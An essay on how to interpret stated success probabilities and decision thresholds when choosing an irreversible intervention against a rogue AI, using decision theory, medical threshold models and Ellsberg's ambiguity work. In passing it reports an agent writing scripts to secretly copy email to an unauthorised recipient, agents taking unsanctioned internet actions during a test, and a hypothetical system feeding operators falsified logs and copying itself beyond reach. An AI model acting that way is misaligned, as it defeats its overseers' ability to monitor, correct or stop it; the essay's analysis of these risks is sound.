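# Stated chances of success and the decision to take an irreversible action

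## What a stated chance of success means

An irreversible intervention is an action whose main effects nobody can undo and which usually allows no second try on the same terms. Examples include military raids, some surgical operations, and any attempt to eliminate an AI system that works against the people who run it. People deciding whether to approve such an action often first hear its success probability, which is the stated chance that it will achieve a defined result within a defined time. The rules for interpreting these probabilities come mostly from decision theory, which studies how to choose consistently when outcomes are uncertain.

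Suppose a response team tells a company's leadership that an attempt to eliminate a rogue AI has a 70 per cent chance of working. A rogue AI is a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend) that is acting outside human control. The team has no record of earlier attempts in which 70 per cent succeeded. The result of this attempt won't settle whether the figure was right either, because a 70 per cent chance is compatible with both success and failure. Decision theorists nevertheless have a fairly exact account of what the team is claiming.

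### A degree of belief

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), an article on intelligence analysis, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Under risk, as in roulette, people can calculate the chances. Under uncertainty, the evidence does not determine the probabilities. A probability is then subjective and measures how strongly a person believes that a statement is true. Two engineers can read the same logs and assign different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake.

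According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*, the surgeon who performed the first human heart transplant gave his patient a 70 per cent chance of survival. Nobody had done the operation before, so he must have been reporting a belief rather than a frequency.

A choice between two bets can put a number on a belief, even one that seems too vague for it. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the fall of a foreign leader as their example, but the same method works here. We could let the head of the response team choose between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the attempt succeeds by midnight on Friday, and the second if someone draws a red marble at that time from an urn of 30 red marbles and 70 black. Both bets pay out at the same moment so that impatience does not affect her choice. If she would rather bet on the attempt, she thinks its chance of success is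 at least 30 per cent. We would then replace black marbles with red ones, a few at a time, and ask her again after each change. If she has no preference once the urn contains 70 red marbles, her probability is 70 per cent.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti expressed the same idea as a price. In his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out, a person's probability for an event is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Inconsistent prices can guarantee a loss. A team that put the chance of success at 70 per cent and the chance of failure at 40 per cent would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets certain to return 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and avoiding one is a standard reason given for making degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

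Betting is an imperfect way to measure what someone believes. People may refuse to bet, or name different prices for buying and selling the same bet, and placing a bet can change the event itself. The encyclopedia also mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been useless to him. A similar problem arises with a rogue AI. If the head of the response team expects a failed attempt to end in catastrophe, a prize won from the urn will be worthless to her whenever the attempt fails, whereas the bet on the attempt pays only when it succeeds. She will therefore favour the bet on the attempt, and comparing it with the urn will give a higher chance of success than she believes. The usual remedy is to ask which terms she would consider fair, without having her actually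 bet, but here she would also have to suppose that the prize kept its value.

Caution can instead lower a stated chance of success. Somebody who believes the chance is 80 per cent may say 70 so that nobody is disappointed later. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to this habit. Fear of a bad outcome belongs in the weighing of outcomes. If an adviser also lowers the probability, the decision-maker can't tell how much of the number reflects evidence and how much reflects caution.

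### Success at what, and by when

Louis Washkansky, the transplant patient, lived for eighteen days after the operation in December 1967, and EBSCO's *Barnard Performs the First Human Heart Transplant* describes the operation as "only partially successful". Whether events bore out the surgeon's optimism depends on what he meant by survival, which could mean coming through the operation or living another year.

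A stated chance of success is easier to misunderstand when the action concerns an AI system. A model is stored as a file of numbers (its weights), and a running copy is a process that a computer executes from that file. A team might sensibly give 95 per cent for stopping one running copy on a known machine within the hour, 70 per cent for removing every copy within a week, and 60 per cent for preventing serious harm over the following year. Someone in a meeting could describe any of these as "the chance that it works".

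Removing every copy includes stopping the known one, so it can't be more likely than stopping that copy by the same deadline. The chance of preventing later harm could be higher or lower than either of these. A surviving copy might sit unused on a forgotten server and hurt nobody, while a fully erased system may have left behind stolen passwords or malicious code that continue to do damage.

The gap between the numbers depends on where copies can run. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe six escalating responses to a system that has escaped control, from monitoring to cutting a data centre off from the electricity grid, and give a reason each might fail. A shutdown by the developer fails if copies are already running on machines the developer does not control. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than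 training one, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to see.

That also makes "every copy removed" hard to check. An operator can see that a process has stopped, but no one has a list of every computer that might hold a copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that a bet on something unverifiable cannot reveal anyone's probability for it, because nobody could ever settle the bet. A team can still hold a belief about whether every copy is gone, but a leader who wants a number that can be checked later should ask for the chance of a proxy event, such as no copy showing activity on any monitored network for ninety days.

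Unstated conditions are as misleading as vague goals. Suppose the 70 per cent assumes that the data-centre operator cooperates, and the chance without cooperation is only 20 per cent. If the operator is as likely to refuse as to help, the overall chance of success is 45 per cent, which is the figure the leadership needs.

Choosing a goal partly means choosing what to protect. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most definitions of loss of control concern the AI itself, and that people may care more about losing the things they want, such as a reliable supply of food. In their account, control also has degrees and levels, so a group can lose it in one area and keep it in another. On that view, an intervention that removed every copy of an AI system but also shut down a region's hospitals would restore one kind of control by giving up another. It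 would still count as a complete success if success were defined only in terms of the AI.

### Diagnosis and execution

The 70 per cent is the chance that the action works. The chance that the system is misaligned is separate, and the evidence about it is often poor. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training meant to help models resist hostile instructions, but said it was uncertain. The scripts alone do not show whether the agent was pursuing an aim of its own or misapplying a defensive habit.

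An AI can also misbehave without being rogue. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, distinguishes an unauthorised action from a failed intervention and from a system that no one can bring back under control. Its main example is a cyber evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and the institute stopped them. By the definitions used here, those agents may have been misaligned, but they did not stay outside human control.

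Other writers draw the boundary differently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, bases his idea of a "potentially rogue" AI on autonomy and the capacity for catastrophic harm. A United Nations scientific panel, as summarized by the Hindustan Times, places loss of control at the point where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Colgan and colleagues exclude misuse by a human operator and ordinary malfunction, because in both cases the authorities can order the system's owner to act. From outside, a system that criminals have hijacked may look much like a rogue one.

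Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an exercise four times in which players acted as senior American security officials during a massive cyberattack. The players favoured mutually incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Above all, they wanted to know quickly who or what was responsible, which may not be possible in a real crisis. Colgan and colleagues describe a system that feeds its operators falsified logs, so that their monitoring shows nothing wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do.

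Invented figures show how the two probabilities combine. Suppose the team is 80 per cent sure that the system is misaligned. If it is, deletion works 70 per cent of the time. If it is not, the system has no reason to resist, and deletion works 95 per cent of the time.

| | Deletion works | Deletion fails |
|---|---|---|
| System is misaligned | 56% | 24% |
| System is not misaligned | 19% | 1% |

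A team that counts every completed deletion as a success can truthfully quote a 75 per cent chance of success. That figure combines a 56 per cent chance of removing a misaligned system with a nearly one-in-five chance that the company destroys a system with nothing wrong with its aims. Doubt about the diagnosis raises the quoted figure here, because harmless systems are easier to delete.

### What nobody can take back

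Erasing the running copies of a system is effectively a long pause if the developer keeps an archived copy of the weights offline. If the developer erases the archive too, nobody can restore the system or examine it to find out whether the diagnosis was correct.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme options against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, including a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown. Engineers can switch a network back on, but they would have to replace electronics that a pulse burned out. Even the shutdown would have some permanent effects, since people could die while hospitals and water systems were cut off, so calling a measure reversible means only that its main effect can be undone.

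Pausing one system in one place by mistake does much less harm than deleting it. When the UK institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, it ended the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour. If the alarm had been false, the staff could have restarted the tests. A pause therefore requires far less certainty than a deletion, though how much less depends on the value of each outcome.

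Waiting can also be irreversible. A report from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. It finds no clear threshold in the industry's safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can notice it and issue an order. A board that postpones its decision for a week may lose the 70 per cent option. Delay is a safe choice when the harm from waiting can be repaired, as when a bank can reverse a run of fraudulent payments. Otherwise, a decision to wait needs justification like any other.

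### Probability, confidence and ambiguity

Two teams can sincerely state the same 70 per cent chance of success but differ in their confidence, if one has rehearsed for weeks on copies of the system and the other has only had a hurried phone call. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, define confidence as the degree to which analysts believe they have a sound basis for their estimate. Confidence can vary independently of the probability. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but both estimates are equally well founded. Conversely, a 50 per cent forecast for an election may come from a rigorous study of a close race or from someone who has never looked at it.

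An official can be nearly certain of a judgement and still report it with low confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that the Syrian site al-Kibar was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgement because he could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike the site.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about what the right probability is. In 2011, advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Good evidence does not always remove such a spread. Climate scientists run detailed simulations, for example, but different models still produce different results.

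In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser reduce the problem to two urns, one with 40 red marbles in a hundred and the other with 80. A player who must draw from one of them, with no idea which is which, has a 60 per cent chance of red. If the evidence made the richer urn twice as likely as the other, the chance would be 67 per cent. Many people resist this and pay extra for an urn whose contents they know, a tendency that economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg showed that this tendency leads to inconsistent choices. Offered an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles or one with an unknown mix, people will pay more for the known urn whether red or black wins, as if each colour were less than 50 per cent likely in the other urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

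The averaging argument is hard to reject for a single attempt, but it would be weaker if the team could try twice. Two draws from an urn known to be 60 per cent red, with the marble put back in between, produce at least one red 84 per cent of the time. For the mystery urn, which is equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent red, the figure is only 80 per cent, because a low share of red marbles reduces the chance of success on both draws. An irreversible intervention allows only one attempt, so the spread between 40 and 80 does not change its chance of success. The spread can still matter beforehand if there is time to gather more information. Friedman and Zeckhauser use "responsiveness" to mean how much an estimate is likely to move in response to new information. If a 60 per cent estimate might become 40 or 80 by next week, a decision-maker has a reason to wait that a settled 60 per cent would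 not provide.

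## How high the chance must be to justify acting

Whether a 70 per cent chance of success is high enough depends on what people stand to gain and lose. A surgeon may reasonably perform an operation with a 20 per cent chance of success on a patient who will otherwise die within days, yet refuse to perform a cosmetic operation that goes well 95 per cent of the time and otherwise kills the patient. Decision theorists would say the two operations have different threshold probabilities, meaning the lowest chance of success at which acting is better than not acting.

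### Deriving the threshold

The calculation needs a number for how good each outcome would be. Let S stand for the value of success, F for the value of failure and N for the value of not acting. If the success probability is p, the average value of acting, weighted by the chances, is pS + (1 − p)F. Acting is better when this average exceeds N, and rearranging the inequality gives

p > (N − F) / (S − F).

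The numerator of the fraction is how much worse failure would be than not acting, and the denominator is how much better success would be than failure.

Suppose the leadership of the company with the rogue AI values removing every copy at 100 and leaving the system running under watch at 40. It values a failed attempt at −60, because the surviving copies would be harder to find. The threshold is then 100/160, or 62.5 per cent, so the response team's 70 per cent is high enough. Now suppose the system starts breaking into other companies' networks, and leaving it running is worth only 10. The threshold falls to 70/160, or 43.75 per cent. The leadership should now approve an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success, which it should have rejected before the break-ins.

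The threshold equals the loss from failing (N − F, here 100) divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from succeeding (S − N, here 60). It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, so multiplying all three values by ten, or adding a thousand to each, does not change it. A leadership that finds the values artificial can instead ask how many times larger the loss would be than the gain. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the loss is three times the gain, it is 75 per cent, and at nine times it is 90 per cent.

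Doctors have used the same reasoning since the 1970s. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold chance of disease as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If a treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, it is worth giving above a 10 per cent chance of disease. This version applies when no further test is available.

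The doctor in that model doubts only the diagnosis, whereas the company doubts both whether its system is misaligned and whether its attempt will work. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) covers both doubts by allowing for treatments that sometimes fail. Suppose that a harmless system is worth 100 if the company leaves it alone and 70 if the company attacks it by mistake, which makes H 30. If the system is misaligned, an attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success has an average value of 52, against 40 for inaction, which makes B 12. The company should then act if it is at least 71 per cent sure of the diagnosis. At a 65 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth only 44, B falls to 4, and the company has to be 88 per cent sure. A team that is 80 per cent sure of its diagnosis should therefore act if the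 chance of success is 70 per cent, but not if it is 65 per cent.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice. The formula assumes that the probability and the values are independent, which is not true when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot. The company would make a similar mistake if it set the value of inaction at 40 partly because the system might be harmless, and then multiplied by its 80 per cent confidence in the diagnosis.

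The values used to set the threshold should be those of the person who has to live with the outcome. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, a patient can weigh the harm of treatment more or less heavily than the harm of disease. For example, an imaginary drug might cause serious bleeding in 2 per cent of patients and prevent 80 per cent of the clots that would otherwise occur in 10 per cent of those with the disease. A patient who thinks a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot should take the drug if the chance of disease is above 25 per cent. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. At a 40 per cent chance of disease, the first patient should take the drug and the second should refuse it, and neither is making an error. Clinicians have made little use of the model, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they act on. Djulbegovic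 and colleagues suspect that part of this gap comes from applying the model to the wrong cases and leaving out patients' values, rather than from bad judgement by doctors.

### When any chance seems enough

If a failed attempt would leave everyone no worse off than inaction, N − F is zero, so the threshold is also zero and any chance of success is enough. This is the argument for giving an experimental drug to a dying patient, and people could make the same argument for a desperate measure against a rogue AI.

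The arithmetic is correct, but the premise that a failed attempt could be no worse than leaving the AI free may be false. Suppose the leadership values leaving the AI free at −60. If a failure would be worth −80, the threshold is 11 per cent rather than zero, and if it would be worth −160, the threshold is 38 per cent. The high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer examined would burn out electronics whether or not copies of the AI survived elsewhere. A failure could therefore leave people without working power or communications and still facing the same AI. The claim that things cannot get worse needs evidence, just as the team's estimate of 70 per cent does.

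People can also misapply last-resort reasoning by ignoring their other options. N is the value of the best course still available if they do not take this action now, which may be much better than doing nothing for ever. Suppose that permanent inaction and failure are both worth −60, but engineers are preparing an operation for next week with a 30 per cent chance of success. Waiting is then worth −12, and the threshold for acting today rises from zero to 30 per cent. An attempt today with a 10 per cent chance would be a mistake if it alerted the system and ruled out next week's operation, because the company would be giving up a 30 per cent chance for a 10 per cent one. Today's attempt would still be worth making if it did not affect the later operation and failure did no other harm.

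N deserves particular scrutiny because the threshold is so sensitive to it. In the original example, lowering the value of inaction by ten points cuts the threshold by more than six percentage points, while lowering the value of failure by ten raises it by only about two. An advocate of action who can't defend a higher chance of success can get the same result by giving inaction a lower value. That estimate is hard to check afterwards, because once the company acts, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

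### Turning a range into one number

A response team may decline to give a single figure and instead report that the chance is between 40 and 80 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that for a choice the leadership must make now, this range is equivalent to a single number. If 40 and 80 are equally plausible, that number is 60, as in their example of two urns. Acting as though the chance were 55 per cent would give more weight to the lower figure, which contradicts the assumption that both are equally plausible.

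By the same reasoning, the width of the range makes no difference. Without information about which values are more likely, a reader should treat both "50 to 70 per cent" and "20 to 100 per cent" as 60 per cent. Vague words also stand for ranges, and can distort what an analyst means. If "remote" covers 0 to 10 per cent, a reader should take it as 5 per cent, which would greatly exaggerate a danger the analyst puts at one in a million.

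The number need not be the midpoint of the estimates, since some deserve more weight than others. Friedman and Zeckhauser discuss the range of estimates that President Obama received in 2011. They would give less weight to a red team, a group assigned to challenge a plan or estimate, if it had been told to be sceptical. They also want analysts to agree on the weights among themselves, since a leader rarely knows enough about the advisers or the evidence to set them well.

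Averaging advisers' estimates can mislead when the advisers have seen different evidence. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both initially estimate a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40. The average is 35, but an analyst who knew about both would probably give a figure above 40. The advisers should therefore share their evidence before anybody combines their estimates.

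The formula lets leaders follow Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice and keep caution out of the probability. If the company's leadership particularly dreads a failed attempt, it can lower F from −60 to −140. The threshold then rises from 62.5 to 75 per cent, and the leadership rejects an attempt with a 70 per cent chance. Anyone who disagrees can see that the dispute is about how bad a failure would be. If the team has also lowered its estimate to 60 per cent out of caution, the same dread counts twice. Lowering the estimate can also be incautious, because it makes inaction more likely, and inaction is the more dangerous mistake when a system is spreading quickly.

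### The case for giving the worst case extra weight

The argument for averaging assumes that people can, or should, attach weights to the figures in a range. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes choices that fit no set of weights. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins, most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

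Preferring red to black suggests that red is more likely than black, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" suggests the reverse. No probabilities fit both choices. They also violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that an event with the same result under both options should not affect the choice between them. Yellow should make no difference, because it loses under both bets in the first choice and wins under both in the second. People who choose this way seem to prefer bets whose chances they know. Red wins one time in three and "black or yellow" wins two times in three, whereas the chances of the other two bets depend on the unknown mix.

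Many of Ellsberg's subjects, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict. Their responses show that people who fully understood the principle could still reject it on reflection. But Ellsberg gathered the responses informally, from a circle of economists and statisticians, so they can't show how common the pattern is in general. Friedman and Zeckhauser hold that analysts can't avoid implying a point estimate. That may be true of what an analyst reports, but Ellsberg's subjects didn't act on a single estimate.

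Ellsberg proposed a rule that would produce such choices. A person calculates the average value of each option twice, once with her best estimate of the probabilities and once with the worst probabilities she still finds reasonable. She then combines the two results, and the more she trusts her best estimate, the more weight she gives the first. He expected this to matter most where evidence is limited, unreliable or conflicting, and gave the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent as an example.

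Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, analysed a stricter rule, which ignores the best estimate. A person with too little information to settle on one set of probabilities works out the average value of each option under every set she thinks possible, then picks the option whose lowest average is highest. This rule is less extreme than assuming that the attempt will fail, because she still averages over success and failure, using the least favourable probability she thinks possible.

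Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions will choose in this way. The condition that captures dislike of ambiguity is that mixing two equally good options never makes them worse. For example, a person might bet on drawing red or black from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. Either bet might have almost no chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to pick the colour gives exactly a 50 per cent chance whatever the urn contains, and someone who dislikes ambiguity will value that protection.

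### Where the two rules part

With S at 100 and F at −60, a range of 40 to 80 per cent leads to the following recommendations.

| Chance used | Reason for using it | Average value of acting | If inaction is worth 40 | If inaction is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Worst plausible chance | 4 | Do not act | Do not act |
| 60% | Both ends equally credible | 36 | Do not act | Act |
| 67% | Upper end twice as credible | 47 | Act | Act |

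When inaction is worth 40 and the two ends are equally credible, the company should hold off under both averaging and the worst-case rule. When inaction is worth only 10, the two rules give different answers, because the average chance of 60 per cent is well above the threshold of 43.75 but the worst plausible chance of 40 is just below it. Under Ellsberg's compromise, the leadership would act as long as it trusted its best estimate of 60 per cent enough to give it more than about 19 per cent of the weight.

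Under the worst-case rule, the decision depends on the lowest plausible chance of success. If that chance were 45 per cent rather than 40, acting would be worth at least 12, and the rule would favour it. If the leadership accepts a sceptical red team's estimate as plausible, that estimate alone could therefore block the attempt, whereas under averaging it would be one among several. People who adopt the rule still have to judge which estimates are credible when they decide which to exclude.

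These calculations also treat the value of inaction as known. If leaving the system running could be worth anything from 0 to 20, the worst case for inaction is 0. The worst case for acting is 4, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule now recommends acting. Ellsberg noted that his own rule would tend to favour familiar courses of action, because people feel they know the risks, and that this confidence may be self-deceptive. Leaving a rogue AI running is not a familiar course of action. Leaders misapply the rule if they use the worst case for the attempt but a comfortable estimate for inaction.

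### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Critics say that people who follow such rules count bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagined a reply from someone who knows that her best estimate rests on little evidence. She would use it to bet pennies, but when the stakes are high she also wants to know how much she could reasonably expect to lose. In his account she is conservative rather than pessimistic, because she doesn't believe the worst case is the most likely but still chooses an option that will do tolerably well if her estimate is wrong.

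Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, including an aversion to information. With the urn of 30 red balls, for example, a woman who follows the worst-case rule prefers to bet on "black or yellow", which wins two times in three, rather than "red or yellow", which may win only one time in three. Suppose she can learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, she wins either way. If it isn't, she must choose between red and black, and the rule now favours red because the urn might contain no black balls. If she is told, she therefore ends up with the "red or yellow" bet. Foreseeing this, she would pay not to be told.

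This result is awkward for anyone deciding on an irreversible intervention, who ought to welcome free evidence. She could avoid it by committing to "black or yellow" in advance and ignoring what she hears, but she would then have to stick to a plan that her own rule no longer supports. The example gives a reason to expect worse long-run results from the behaviour of Ellsberg's subjects, at least for people who reapply the worst-case rule each time they learn something. Ellsberg had argued that there was no obvious reason to expect this.

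The best argument on the other side comes from Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009). In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, they point out that any choice of probabilities made without information is arbitrary, and they think it more rational to admit this than to pretend to know. The argument is strongest when a team has no basis for saying whether 40 or 80 per cent is more plausible, because the 60 per cent then comes from a convention of weighting the two equally. It is weaker when the team has rehearsed the operation and can give reasons for its weights.

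Advisers can do their job without settling this dispute. Under either approach they should report their honest best estimate, since a leader who wants to give extra weight to the worst case can do so herself. To do that, she also needs the lowest chance that her advisers consider plausible. Friedman and Zeckhauser's preferred report, a point estimate with a statement of how far it might move, would not give her that figure.

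### Consistent choices and sound ones

The formula can show what a decision implies about the value of inaction. If success is worth 100 and failure −60, leaders who approve an attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success must value inaction at no more than 52. If they then reject another attempt with the same stakes and a 75 per cent chance, at least one of the two decisions is a mistake, unless they have another reason for the rejection, such as greater ambiguity.

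A team can reason consistently from wrong probabilities or values. If it starts out certain that a system is hostile, it can obey all of Savage's principles and never correct itself, because under the standard rule for updating beliefs no evidence can lower a probability of 100 per cent. It may also be consistently overconfident about its own plans. No calculation can establish that inaction is worth 40 rather than 60. If inaction is worth 60, the threshold is 75 per cent and the leadership should reject an attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success.

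Leaders may also need to justify the estimates they act on to the people who would bear the harm. In their article on analytic confidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that the reliability of the evidence has no direct role in the classical theory, but argue that it matters ethically and politically. American jurors should not convict someone merely because guilt seems likely, and most criminal trials require them to be unanimous. Governments face similar demands when they use force. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, State Department analysts disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to build uranium centrifuges. Many observers have since argued that the Bush administration should not have acted on that claim without conclusively rebutting the dissent.

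## Acting now or waiting for better odds

With success worth 100, inaction 40 and failure −60, a 70 per cent chance of success is above the threshold of 62.5 per cent. The company with the rogue AI should therefore prefer making the attempt to never making it, but acting today may still be wrong. Leaders can often wait a week and learn more, and the new information may show that the attempt would have been a mistake.

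In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning more before making a decision. It excludes the cost of the delay, which leaders have to subtract separately. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes measuring it either as the increase in the average value of the decision or as the most a person should pay for the information. The two measures agree for the company as long as it counts the cost of delay in the same points as the outcomes.

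### How far the estimate might move

Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend reporting an estimate's responsiveness. To do this, an analyst chooses a period that suits the decision, then says how far the estimate could move in that time and why. In their later article on confidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that further study is more likely to change analysts' minds when they have more resources. A leader who asks how much the 70 per cent might change should therefore say how many people and how much time the team can have.

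An estimate based on weak evidence can still be unresponsive. Any figure for the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, but another month of study would hardly change it. A well-supported estimate can be very responsive if a decisive test result is due tomorrow.

Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate responsiveness with three scenarios. In each, analysts put the chance that Osama bin Laden is living in the compound at 70 per cent and look one month ahead. The same figures can describe what the company's response team might learn in a week.

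- **Log review.** The team can only reread the logs it already has. Its estimate is equally likely to end the week at 60, 70 or 80 per cent.
- **Replica test.** The team can try its deletion tool on a replica of the network. There is a 75 per cent chance that the estimate rises to 80, a 20 per cent chance that it falls to 50, and a 5 per cent chance that the test shows the tool cannot work.
- **Search for copies.** The team can look for every machine that holds a copy. There is a 35 per cent chance of finding that all the copies are within reach, which would make success certain, and a 15 per cent chance of finding one that is out of reach, which would make it impossible. Otherwise the estimate stays at 70.

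### Why the average cannot change

In each case, the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, is 70 per cent. For the replica test, the sum is 0.75 × 80 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 = 70. (The footnote in which Friedman and Zeckhauser check these averages swaps the labels of the second and third scenarios, but the sums are correct.)

The team's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates it expects it might hold next week. If it expected that average to be 75 per cent, it would already have grounds for saying 75 today. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this to a share price. Investors who expect the price to rise buy the share now, and their buying raises the price until they no longer expect a gain. The same conclusion follows from the rules of probability, because the chance of success is the average of the chances given each possible piece of news, weighted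 by how likely that news is.

Leaders can use this rule to check what a team tells them. Suppose it says that a good test result would raise its estimate to 80 per cent and any other result would leave it at 70. If a good result is possible, the average of those figures, weighted by their probabilities, is more than 70. The team has therefore either understated its present estimate or overlooked a result that would lower it. An estimate can still be more likely to rise than fall by next week. The replica test, for example, is three times as likely to raise the team's estimate as to lower it, but any fall would be larger than the rise.

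The rule applies only to estimates of the same event. If engineers spend the week building a second deletion tool, they may reasonably give an attempt today a 70 per cent chance of success and an attempt next Friday 80 per cent, because the two attempts are different operations. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar distinction between a change in the world, such as bin Laden fleeing the compound, and a change in what analysts believe about it.

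### What a week of work is worth

An attempt today has an average value of 52. If the company waits, it can make the attempt only if the news is good. After the replica test, an estimate of 80 per cent would make the attempt worth 68, so the company should go ahead. An estimate of 50 per cent would make it worth 20, and an estimate of zero would make it worth −60. In either case the company should choose inaction, which is worth 40. Waiting for the test therefore has an average value of 0.75 × 68 + 0.25 × 40, or 61. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

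| Work done during the week | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log review | 52 | 53.3 | 1.3 |
| Replica test | 52 | 61 | 9 |
| Search for copies | 52 | 67 | 15 |

If a week's delay loses the company 5 points, it should act now when it can only reread the logs, but wait when it can run a replica test or a search. The estimate is 70 per cent in every row, so a leader who hears only that number can't tell which situation she is in. An infallible prediction would let the company collect 100 points in the 70 per cent of cases where the attempt would work and 40 in the rest, for an average of 82. Such a prediction would be worth only 30 points, so no investigation into the chance of success can justify a delay that loses more than that.

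All of the gain from waiting comes from avoiding mistakes. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derives the rule that a firm should commit to a project it cannot undo only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information would reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. The search for copies has a 15 per cent chance of showing that the attempt must fail. That discovery would leave the company with 40 instead of −60, a gain of 100 points, so the search is worth 15 points. The 35 per cent chance of learning that success is certain adds nothing, because the company would have made the attempt anyway.

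A favourable test result can change the decision when the present estimate is below the threshold. At 55 per cent, the company should not act today. If a test is equally likely to move the estimate to 35 or 75 per cent, the company would still not act at 35, but at 75 the attempt would be worth 60 points. The test is therefore worth 10 points.

A test can therefore change an estimate without being worth anything. Suppose a test is equally likely to raise or lower an estimate by ten percentage points. It is worth 8 points if the estimate starts exactly at the threshold of 62.5 per cent, 2 points if it starts at 70, and nothing if it starts at 80, because even the worse result would leave the estimate above the threshold. The value of a test also depends on the stakes. If inaction is worth 10 rather than 40, the threshold falls to 43.75 per cent, and the log review is worth nothing, the replica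 test 3.5 points and the search 10.5. Only the search would then justify a delay that loses 5 points.

Bernanke warns that a project's expected return is a poor guide to when to commit to it. A small return can justify immediate investment while a much larger one justifies waiting. A team that is sure its estimate will stay at 64 per cent gains only 2.4 points by acting rather than doing nothing, but it should act now because it has nothing to gain from further study. Another team might put its chance of success at 85 per cent and have a test tomorrow that will show whether the action would succeed. The test is worth 15 points, so this team should wait if a day's delay would lose it less than that, even though its odds are much better.

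### Which question to investigate

These calculations assume that inaction is worth 40 whatever the team discovers. This simplification can exaggerate the value of waiting. If the search finds a copy out of reach, the system has spread, so leaving it running may be worth 0. Inaction could still be worth 40 on average if it were worth about 47 in the other cases. The search would then be worth 9 points instead of 15, because the company would avoid a failed attempt but be left with inaction worth 0 instead of 40.

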